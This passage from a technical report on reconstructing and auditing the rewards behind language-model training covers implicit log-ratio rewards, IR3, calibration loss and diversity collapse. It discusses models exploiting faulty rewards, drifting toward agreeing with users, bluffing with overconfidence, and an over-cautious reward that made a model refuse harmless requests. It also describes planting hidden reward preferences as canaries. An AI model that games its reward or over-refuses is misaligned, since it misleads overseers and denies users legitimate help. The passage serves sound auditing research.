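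That ambiguity is tolerable for much of what this report asks. To tell whether a reward favored unhedged answers over hedged ones, we only need the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Predicting the reward in other environments is much harder. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit one environment perfectly and still imply any values for actions whose results differ in another. Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's result as well as the action itself, which seems reasonable for an agent whose tools or users behave differently from those in training.

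They also prove that combining sources of evidence with different ambiguities narrows the group of possible rewards. Preference pairs wouldn't supply the per-prompt constant, because judges only compare answers to the same prompt. Evidence from several environments is more promising. In the example above, a second model trained on the same reward from a starting point that did produce short, confident answers would show whether the reward was A or B. The theorems all assume unlimited data and a policy that follows the formula exactly, so the results can only be worse in practice.

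The inversion also yields a "reward" for any two models, whether or not a reward was used in training. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) treats SFT as learning an implicit reward. Log ratios add up across training stages, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant mixes the effects of imitation with those of preference training. Isolating the reward requires the checkpoint from just before the reward stage.

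### Log ratios on text the models did not write

Anyone with both sets of weights can compute the log ratio of any text, but the ratio can be badly wrong on text that neither model would write. This makes it risky to tell reward A from reward B by writing a short, confident answer and a short, hedged one by hand and comparing their log ratios.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model computes its score by applying a linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole answer. An implicit one uses $\beta$ times the log ratio, as DPO does. The team trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same preference pairs and loss.

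In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The team wrote four answers that agreed, labelled as chosen, and four that disagreed, labelled as rejected. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. The team then reworded the answers without changing their meaning. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

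This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer takes probability away from other plausible tokens, such as "Sure". Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step changes the score of an answer outside the training data, assuming for simplicity that the internal representations stay fixed. An explicit model's score goes up if the answer's representation is more like that of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. Representations largely encode meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer goes up too. For an implicit model, the change also depends on a coefficient for each pair of tokens in the two answers. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are the same and tends to be negative when they are different but occur in similar contexts, as synonyms do, so a paraphrase's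 score can go down.

The effect was smaller on realistic data and not always in the same direction. The team trained reward models from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, and measured how often the reward models ranked pairs correctly.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
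| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

So the log ratio has a particular weakness with rewording, rather than being a worse measure overall. That is a problem for an auditor who tests hand-edited answers, because the edits are rewordings. These models learned from fixed preference pairs, and the problem may be smaller for a model trained with reinforcement learning on its own, more varied answers.

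Log ratios have a clear advantage over reading samples when training makes a kind of answer much more probable but still leaves it rare. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. The models distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3% of the time but never produced a correct one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point advantage in reward corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, but an answer that began at one in a billion would still appear only about once in 45,000 samples. Its log ratio would reveal the preference, while an ordinary set of samples would probably not contain the answer.

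### Reconstruction from sorted examples

One can also train a separate network to score answers, using examples from the two language models, instead of using the log ratio directly. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two very small models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, named for their parameter counts. Both had already been through SFT. The team trained them with reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier that gave higher rewards to less toxic text, so the true reward was known.

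The reconstruction adapts classic maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning. The classic version describes each text by a list of features and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. It finds the weights under which the trained model's average features outscore those of every alternative policy by the widest margin. It then creates a new policy from those weights, adds it to the alternatives, and repeats until the margin is negligible.

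For language models, the team used the network's internal representation of a text as features. They froze the network and trained only a linear layer to turn these features into a score $\hat R$. Each training step compared a non-toxic text with a toxic one. With $d = \hat R(\text{non-toxic}) - \hat R(\text{toxic})$, the loss was $-d$ when the non-toxic text scored higher and $-2d$ when it scored lower. This pushed the scores apart and penalized a wrong order twice as heavily. The main experiments used a weight on mistakes of 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one, instead of 2.

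The reconstructed rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the 70M model and 88.5% for the 410M model. Adding toxic words to a clean sentence lowered its reward, and removing them from a toxic sentence raised it. Training the original SFT models on the reconstructed rewards gave results similar to the first round of RLHF. On a standard set of risky prompts, the 70M model's probability of toxic output was 12.4% after SFT, 6.7% after the original RLHF and 6.2% after training on the reconstruction.

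These numbers are weaker evidence than they look because the training examples were already sorted by toxicity. Each training round drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500. With examples sorted this way, almost any text classifier would learn to detect toxicity, whatever the reward had been. If the classifier used as the reward had also favoured short sentences, this procedure would not have revealed it. The 70M reconstruction was no better than chance when the original RLHF run had gone badly, which suggests that the trained model's behaviour mattered as well as the sorting.

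The experiment is more useful for showing how loosely the data constrain the reward. The team kept the reward model from each of 60 training rounds. Eight of those for the 70M model classified text about equally well but distributed their scores differently. Some gave toxic text strongly negative scores, while others mainly gave high scores to non-toxic text. In one of the failed reconstructions, the average scores for the two kinds of text were about 406 and 407, which shows how little the absolute numbers mean. Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety among the reward models as a strength because a developer can choose whichever reward suits a purpose, but it is a problem for someone trying to find out what the original reward was.

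### Reconstruction from samples alone

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for sorting. Its method requires only samples from the model before training, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the model after it, $\pi_{\text{new}}$. For each prompt, the researchers take one answer from the new model and $K$ answers from the old one, shuffle them, and train a network to pick out the one from the new model.

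The best possible guess follows from Bayes' rule. Before anyone reads the answers, each is equally likely to be the new model's. Once they are known, the probability that answer $i$ is the new model's is

$$P(i) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}{\sum_j \pi_{\text{new}}(y_j)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j)} = \frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}$$

The second step uses the tilt formula, and $Z$ cancels because all the answers share a prompt. If training made one answer four times as likely and left four others unchanged, there is a $4/(4+4) = 50\%$ chance that the new model wrote the first answer.

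The network gives each answer a score $s$, and its loss is the usual one for choosing among several options:

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s(y_{\text{new}})}}{e^{s(y_{\text{new}})} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(y_j)}}$$

With enough data, the loss is lowest when $s$ equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. Beigi and colleagues begin their derivation with $\beta$ and then drop it, which amounts to setting it to 1. Dropping it doesn't affect the rankings, but the scores are in units of $\beta$, so they don't give the size of the original rewards. The network is an explicit reward model in Razin and colleagues' sense, so it may handle paraphrases better than the raw log ratio, though the *IR3* experiments didn't test this directly.

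To check the method, the team trained Meta's Llama-2-7B against five known reward models and tried to recover each one from samples. The paper's introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, but its results show rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and ordinary correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between the reconstructed and true rewards. The reconstruction agreed with the true reward on about 86% of pairs, and on about 91% of the answers in the top tenth, where exploitation of a faulty reward should be easiest to see. The method needed many samples. In one test, the rank correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 sets of answers and levelled off at 0.89 with 50,000.

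A correlation of 0.89 is impressive for a method that works without access to any rewards, but it leaves about a fifth of the variation in the reward unexplained. A side preference, such as one for agreeing with users, could easily be part of that fifth, so the method may still miss a fault.

The team also trained a fresh copy of the old model on the reconstructed reward. Averaged over the five reward models, GPT-4 preferred the copy's answers to the original trained model's 48% of the time, close to an even split. This confirms that the reconstruction captures the change in behaviour, but it can't show that the reward is the right one, because Rewards A and B produce the same policy from the same starting point and would both pass this test. DPO copied the trained model slightly better (49.6%) without building a separate reward, using the trained model's answers as chosen and the old model's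 as rejected.

### Finding the faulty part of a reconstructed reward

What the separate network offers is a score that researchers can take apart. Its last step is a weighted sum of internal activations, $s = w \cdot h + b$. Beigi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If $d_i$ is an entry and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active, then $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$ plus a constant, and the score becomes

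$$s \approx \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c, \qquad \omega_i = w \cdot d_i$$

Each term is one feature's contribution to the score of one answer. The autoencoder's training puts extra weight on errors that would change the score, so that its limited capacity goes to features that affect the reward.

To decide which features were faulty, the team used answers they already knew were faulty. They averaged each feature's contribution over those answers and flagged the feature if it raised the score and its average was more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. GPT-4o then read the passages that activated each flagged feature most and summarised what they had in common.

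For a reward that favoured length, the team flagged 22 features in four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For a reward that favoured excessive caution, they flagged 19, covering stock refusals, hedging and appeals to safety. They then used the flagged features' total contribution to detect faulty answers. The table shows the chance that a faulty answer gets a higher detection score than a sound one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The first fault is synthetic and comes from the model over-optimising an imperfect reward model.

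| Fault | Training reward | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimised reward model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The paper's claim that the method found these features without being told what to look for is only partly true, because the method needed around 100 to 500 examples of each fault, though no descriptions. According to the limitations section, this requires some knowledge of what the fault looks like and makes the method less useful for unexpected faults. The comparison in the table also somewhat favours the method, since neither the training reward nor the simple rules had learned from labelled examples. A classifier trained on the same examples would be a stronger baseline.

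Retraining gave better evidence that the flagged features mattered. When the team subtracted them from the reconstructed reward and retrained the cautious model, the model refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and refused slightly more of the harmful ones.

A developer who can query the reward directly doesn't need examples of the fault. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that compares a model's answers at successive checkpoints during training. A language model reads the answers whose rewards the current explanation predicts worst and proposes, in plain English, what the reward might favour. The method keeps the proposal that most improves the prediction, checks that other models can apply the description consistently, and repeats. The resulting short lists of descriptions accounted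 for more than 90% of the behaviour of popular open reward models, and in a case study on safety they revealed that the model was becoming more willing to discuss illegal acts. But the method measures its success against the actual reward scores, which an outsider with two sets of weights doesn't have. The outsider could perhaps use a reconstructed reward instead, though this would add the reconstruction's errors.

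Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) examine the trained language model's activations in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They coined the term "learned feedback pattern" for an activation pattern that a model acquires during RLHF and that improves its performance on the fine-tuning task. They hypothesise that if a model has learned the feedback accurately, answers that would have received similar feedback should produce consistent activation patterns. Their work concerns what the model learned from the reward, which may differ from what the reward favoured.

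### Large biases behind small changes

All these methods depend on the reward changing the model detectably. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, measured how much of a planted preference shows up in the trained model. The three Google researchers wanted to help outsiders detect whether a company had trained a model on its users' private documents. They proposed putting a rare marker in some documents and, whenever the marker was present, giving better feedback to answers that contained an odd string, such as a row of emoji or a meaningless "signature" in capitals. If the company trained on the documents, its model should become slightly more likely to produce the string when the marker is present.

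They planted the preference in 1% of the training examples and kept it mild. An answer normally had a 40% or 60% chance of positive feedback, depending on its quality, and the string could change that by at most ten percentage points. The reward model still learned the preference clearly. The marker raised its average score for an answer with the string by 0.48 points on a question-answering dataset and 0.53 on a meeting-summary dataset. In the language models trained on that reward, the marker raised the log-probability of the string by only about 0.08 and 0.12. Dividing these increases by the reward model's, the researchers conclude that about 17% and 23% of the bias reached the language models.

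Those percentages need care because they divide a change in log-probability by a number of reward points, and under the tilt formula the two are the same size only when $\beta = 1$. Training used KL weights of 0.01 for PPO, the usual algorithm in early RLHF, and 0.04 for GRPO. At the optimum, a difference of 0.48 points should therefore have moved the log-probability by roughly 48 or 12. It moved by 0.08, so training clearly ended far from the optimum for this behaviour. Someone who inverted the formula with these values of $\beta$ would have estimated the planted preference at 0.0008 or 0.0032 points, which is 600 or 150 times too small.

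This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already tries, and models hardly ever write a meaningless string of capitals unprompted. The researchers had to add an instruction to the training prompts asking for the string when the marker was present, so that the models would produce it often enough to learn from. Training shifts common behaviours far more easily. Olmo's preference data favoured agreeable text only slightly in any one pair, yet the model's rate of caving more than doubled. The size of a drift is therefore not in fixed proportion to the size of the bias behind it.

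Even with a known marker and a known string, detection was unreliable. The researchers trained 100 small models on each dataset, half with the documents and half without. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without the documents, the test detected 67% of the models trained with them on the first dataset and 60% on the second. When the researchers planted the preference in only 0.1% of the examples, the average shift was close to zero.

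## What lost calibration says about the reward

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Base models often come close to this, while chat models tend to be too confident. This overconfidence doesn't by itself show that the reward favoured bluffing. Some rewards do favour it, but a faultless reward can also make a model overconfident.

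### Measuring confidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

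Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right. It gives the other 40 with 55% confidence and gets 22 of them (55%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$.

A model can have an ECE of zero and still only be guessing. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 25% to every option of every four-option question. AUROC, a separate measure, is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. It is 0.5 when a model's confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

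Researchers take a language model's confidence either from the probabilities of its answer tokens, such as the letter B, or from what it writes when asked how sure it is, such as "Confidence: 8". The difference matters a lot for inferring a reward because a reward model's input is the text of the answer. The reward model can score the words "Confidence: 8" like any other feature, so the covariance rule applies to them. Its input doesn't include the probability the language model gave to the letter B, so overconfident token probabilities must be a by-product of which answers the reward favoured and how strongly training optimised for them.

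### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

The best-known case is GPT-4. OpenAI's histograms from 2023 show an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint the histograms in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and explain why a base model should start out calibrated. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. If its high probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so a well-trained model should no longer have that error. A typical chat reward does not penalise miscalibration in this way.

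More recent measurements on open models show much larger changes. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pairs of base and chat models on 22,267 factual questions, using the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as its confidence. The last column counts wrong answers with at least 95% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
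| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

Accuracy also fell, which would raise ECE even if confidence had stayed the same. But the drop in accuracy can account for at most about two fifths of the increase in any pair, so the chat models were also more confident.

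Some of the added confidence comes from the chat format, the markers that tell a model it is answering a user. In a separate comparison by Huang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 as a chat model with the chat format, and 108 as a chat model with the base model's plain prompts. Dropping the format removed 85% of the increase for LLaMA-3-8B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' view that most of the effect comes from the weights. By contrast, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, across six model pairs, fine-tuning added 13.1 points of expected calibration error and the chat format added only another 2.7.

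Fine-tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and chat models on sorting user requests by intent. Five chat models were worse calibrated than their base models and three were better calibrated, including Qwen2.5-3B, whose ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that calibration got worse on many multiple-choice measures but improved on some measures that weren't multiple-choice. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose four poorly calibrated models for their experiments and left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B chat model, whose calibration was decent.

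Researchers have proposed three main causes of overconfidence, and each should leave somewhat different signs.

| Proposed cause | Signs to expect |
|---|---|
| Raters and reward models prefer confident wording | The model states more confidence, and an answer scores higher when only its stated confidence goes up |
| A right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing | Wrong guesses replace "I don't know" |
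| Optimisation sharpens the probabilities | The model prefers the same answers as before but gives them higher probabilities, especially when $\beta$ is small |

### When confident wording scores higher

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models directly. They took answers from a standard set of preference pairs and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy of an answer with a high confidence score than to the same answer with a low one, even if the answer was the rejected one in its pair.

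Preference data rarely contain such scores, so the reward models probably generalized from something else they had learned to reward, such as assertive wording. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Leng and colleagues didn't test the raters, though, and not all raters share this preference. The InstructGPT team suspected that its contractors had rewarded too much hedging.

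The effect on trained models is less consistent than the paper suggests. It reports that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B answering directly, ECE for stated confidence fell on four of the six test sets. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it fell from 0.208 after SFT to 0.173 after RLHF. Accuracy had improved, and the reward had no confidence scores to act on because the training prompts never asked for them. When the team added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, ECE was higher than after SFT on five of the six sets, including CommonsenseQA, where it was 0.222 despite the better accuracy.

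The team then retrained the reward model so that high confidence scored better on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. With the same prompts and the new reward model, ECE fell on all six sets. On CommonsenseQA it fell from 0.222 to 0.121, while accuracy hardly changed (77.5% and 77.1%). This is good evidence that the reward model's bias had inflated the stated confidence.

The repaired model's confidence still didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well. Its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.61 on the six sets, and on CommonsenseQA it was 0.56, below the SFT model's 0.59. Most of the improvement in ECE probably came from lower stated confidence overall.

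### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues focus on how tests and rewards treat answers that admit doubt. Suppose a checker gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Under this grading, admitting ignorance is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

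"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. The exception, WildBench, may give it partial credit. Benchmarks aren't training rewards, but developers use them to choose between models, and RLVR often uses the same grading as its reward.

A penalty for wrong answers would fix the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, then guessing with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

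$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer costs nine points and a guess is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, so that a model knows when to hold back.

The ordinary checker rewards correct answers accurately, but it is misspecified if its developers also wanted the model to admit doubt. It scores "B" and "B, but I'm only half sure" the same, so it doesn't directly reward confident wording. By the covariance rule, stated confidence could still rise if the more confident of two answers to the same question is more often right.

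Some loss of calibration may come from training that does what developers want. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that a base model that predicts text well will invent some facts, because it spreads probability over plausible statements it can't check. Training it to invent fewer can make its probabilities match ordinary text less well. This calibration is over whole statements and differs from what ECE measures on exam questions, but the result is another reason not to treat every loss of calibration as a fault in the reward.

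### When a correct reward sharpens the probabilities

A calibrated model might give one answer 60% probability and another 40% on a certain type of question. The first answer is then right on 60% of such questions and the second on the other 40%. The model can't tell the questions where the first answer is right from those where the second is, so it responds to each answer's average reward. If a checker gives one point for a correct answer, the first answer averages 0.6 points and the second 0.4. These averages equal each answer's chance of being right, so there is no error in this reward.

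With $\beta = 0.2$, the tilt formula gives the first answer a new probability of

$$\frac{0.6\,e^{0.6/0.2}}{0.6\,e^{0.6/0.2} + 0.4\,e^{0.4/0.2}} = \frac{12.05}{12.05 + 2.96} \approx 0.80$$

The model is now 80% confident in an answer that is still right 60% of the time. If it always gives its more probable answer, its ECE on these questions has risen from 0 to 0.20. Its confidence would be 65% with $\beta = 1$, 92% with $\beta = 0.1$, and 100% with no penalty.

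The model has become better at earning the reward. When it sampled at the original probabilities, it was right $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time, and now it is right 56% of the time. It would do best, at 60%, by always giving the first answer. Any reward for correctness encourages a model to choose the likelier answer more often, which raises its token probabilities above its accuracy. This also makes its answers less varied, which the next section covers. Overconfidence alone therefore doesn't prove a fault in the reward.

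This kind of overconfidence should be fairly easy to undo with temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by one number fitted on questions with known answers. That flattens the probabilities without changing which answer is most likely. In the example, training multiplied the log-odds of the leading answer by about 3.5 if it started at 60% and by 2.8 if it started at 90%, so a single temperature of around 3 would undo most of the change.

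Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, found something similar in real models. Temperature scaling lowered ECE on multiple-choice questions from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. When a base model and its chat version chose the same answer, their intermediate layers made similar predictions, but the chat model was more confident at the final layer. When they chose different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer, so training had done more than sharpen the old probabilities. Temperature scaling can correct any roughly uniform excess of confidence, so its success doesn't prove that sharpening was the cause.

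### Collapse onto one option

Xiao and colleagues trace overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. This too can happen with a correct reward. Suppose 70% of judges prefer answer A to answer B. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to their judgments scores A higher than B by $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ points. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal trained model will give A rather than B 99.98% of the time. DPO adds another problem when each pair has only one judgment, because its loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two answers becomes.

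The researchers argue that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The model's confident errors fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't vary the strength of preference training to see whether overconfidence changed with it.

They did show that the damage takes little training to repair. They fine-tuned four preference-trained models on the correct answer letters for 3,000 questions from three multiple-choice datasets, then tested them on other questions from the same datasets.

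| Model | ECE after preference training | With temperature scaling | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Accuracy rose by one to four points. The repair also worked on a dataset the models hadn't trained on, where Olmo's ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.023. The temperature fitted on the original datasets only lowered it to 0.116. So a single temperature is not always enough, and the excess confidence probably differs between kinds of question.

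Such a quick repair suggests suppression, although the labelled answers also taught the models something new. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence about stated confidence. The paper identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to confidence in base models and adds it to the matching chat models as they run. This still shifted the chat models' stated confidence in all three model families tested, so fine-tuning had not erased the signal.

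Restoring calibration by training on correct answers doesn't identify what caused its loss. This training uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, which pushes probabilities towards calibration wherever they start. It should therefore work about equally well whether a biased reward made the model overconfident or a correct reward sharpened its probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also reports restoring reliable confidence with supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, but that result doesn't identify the cause either.

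### Changing the reward

As with the swapped labels in Olmo's preference data, training two copies of a model in the same way but with different rewards gives stronger evidence than comparing one model before and after training. Sharpening and general disturbance of the weights should affect both copies, so a consistent difference between them comes from the reward. Leng and colleagues' experiment with the retrained reward model came close to this design.

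Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed a right-or-wrong reward so that it also pays for honest doubt. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of

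$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its chance of being right $p$, where the reward is $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%.

Not every proper scoring rule would work. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, the honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07. The reward would then favor a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

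The team trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model, without a KL penalty, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question. They also tested the trained models on six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
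|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

According to the paper's summary, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA it lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. That 0.37 equals the model's error rate, as it would if the model gave every answer with complete certainty. The ECE of 0.46 on the other datasets also equals the error rate there. The model seems to have stated near-total confidence everywhere, and its calibration improved only where it got more answers right. Someone who looked only at the change in ECE on HotpotQA would have missed this overconfidence.

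RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the improvement came from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most came from training. The model trained on the ordinary reward still had an expected calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 elsewhere when given the same request. The RLCR model had errors of 0.09 and 0.26 without the request.

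The two runs differed in more than the reward, however. The RLCR model practised stating its confidence throughout training, while the other model had to do so only when tested. A third run that required confidence scores but rewarded only correctness would separate the effect of practice from that of the reward. Rewarding calibration might also fix overconfidence whatever its cause, so a successful fix doesn't prove what the cause was. The experiment shows that a reward can control stated confidence and that a right-or-wrong reward left it badly calibrated, but not that that reward had favoured bluffing.

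Researchers could test sharpening by keeping the preferences the same and changing how far training can push the model. Huang and colleagues did roughly this with DPO on Mistral-7B. They capped how far apart training could drive the preferred and rejected answers, and the cap depended on the model's uncertainty. The capped model made up to 35% fewer confident errors than one trained with standard DPO, and scored about the same on general reasoning tests. This result comes from training over the preference data several times, and the cap has little effect in more ordinary runs. In those long runs, at least, a good part of the overconfidence came from how hard training pushed the model towards the preferences, so it would have been misleading evidence of what people preferred.

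## What lost variety says about the reward

A chat model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. The sharpening that makes a model overconfident on exam questions also causes this repetition on open-ended requests, where many answers are equally good. The repetition could mean that the reward favoured familiar text, but it could also come from a correct reward combined with a weak KL penalty, or from the way reinforcement learning updates a model.

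### Wording, meaning and viewpoint

To measure variety of wording, researchers sample several answers to one prompt and count the distinct n-grams (runs of, say, one to five words), usually with a correction for length. To measure variety of meaning, they use a second network to turn each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions, and then subtract the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers from one. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, which is 1 for sixteen copies of one answer and 16 for sixteen unrelated answers.

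Two answers can be about the same thing and still take opposite sides, so variety of viewpoint needs its own measure. One option is a classifier that judges whether one answer contradicts another or follows from it. For survey questions with fixed options, researchers can compare the model's answers directly with people's, using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

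If 60% of people agree with a statement and the model agrees every time, the distance is 0.4.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled comparison of two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts, one with SFT alone and one with SFT followed by RLHF. The RLHF version's summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning, but the two versions did not differ meaningfully on the contradiction measure.

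Measures of variety can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that Olmo 3's stories became more varied in wording after fine-tuning but much less varied in meaning. A study that only counted n-grams would have reported an increase in variety.

For inferring a reward, the useful measure is how much variety a model lost among answers that are about equally good. Some of a base model's variety consists of wrong answers and rambling, which any sensible reward would remove. Losing variety can also bring a model closer to human text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared models with the text they were meant to imitate and found that some were too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

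### A reward for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that much of this loss starts with the people who judge the answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things they have seen before, and that they find easily processed text more truthful. Raters should therefore favour familiar text over unusual text of equal quality, which is what typicality bias means. The researchers use a base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is and write the reward as

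$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual quality, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt and so has no effect on the trained policy.

Now put this reward into the tilt formula, with the base model as the reference policy. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln \pi_{\text{base}}}$ is just $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, the result is

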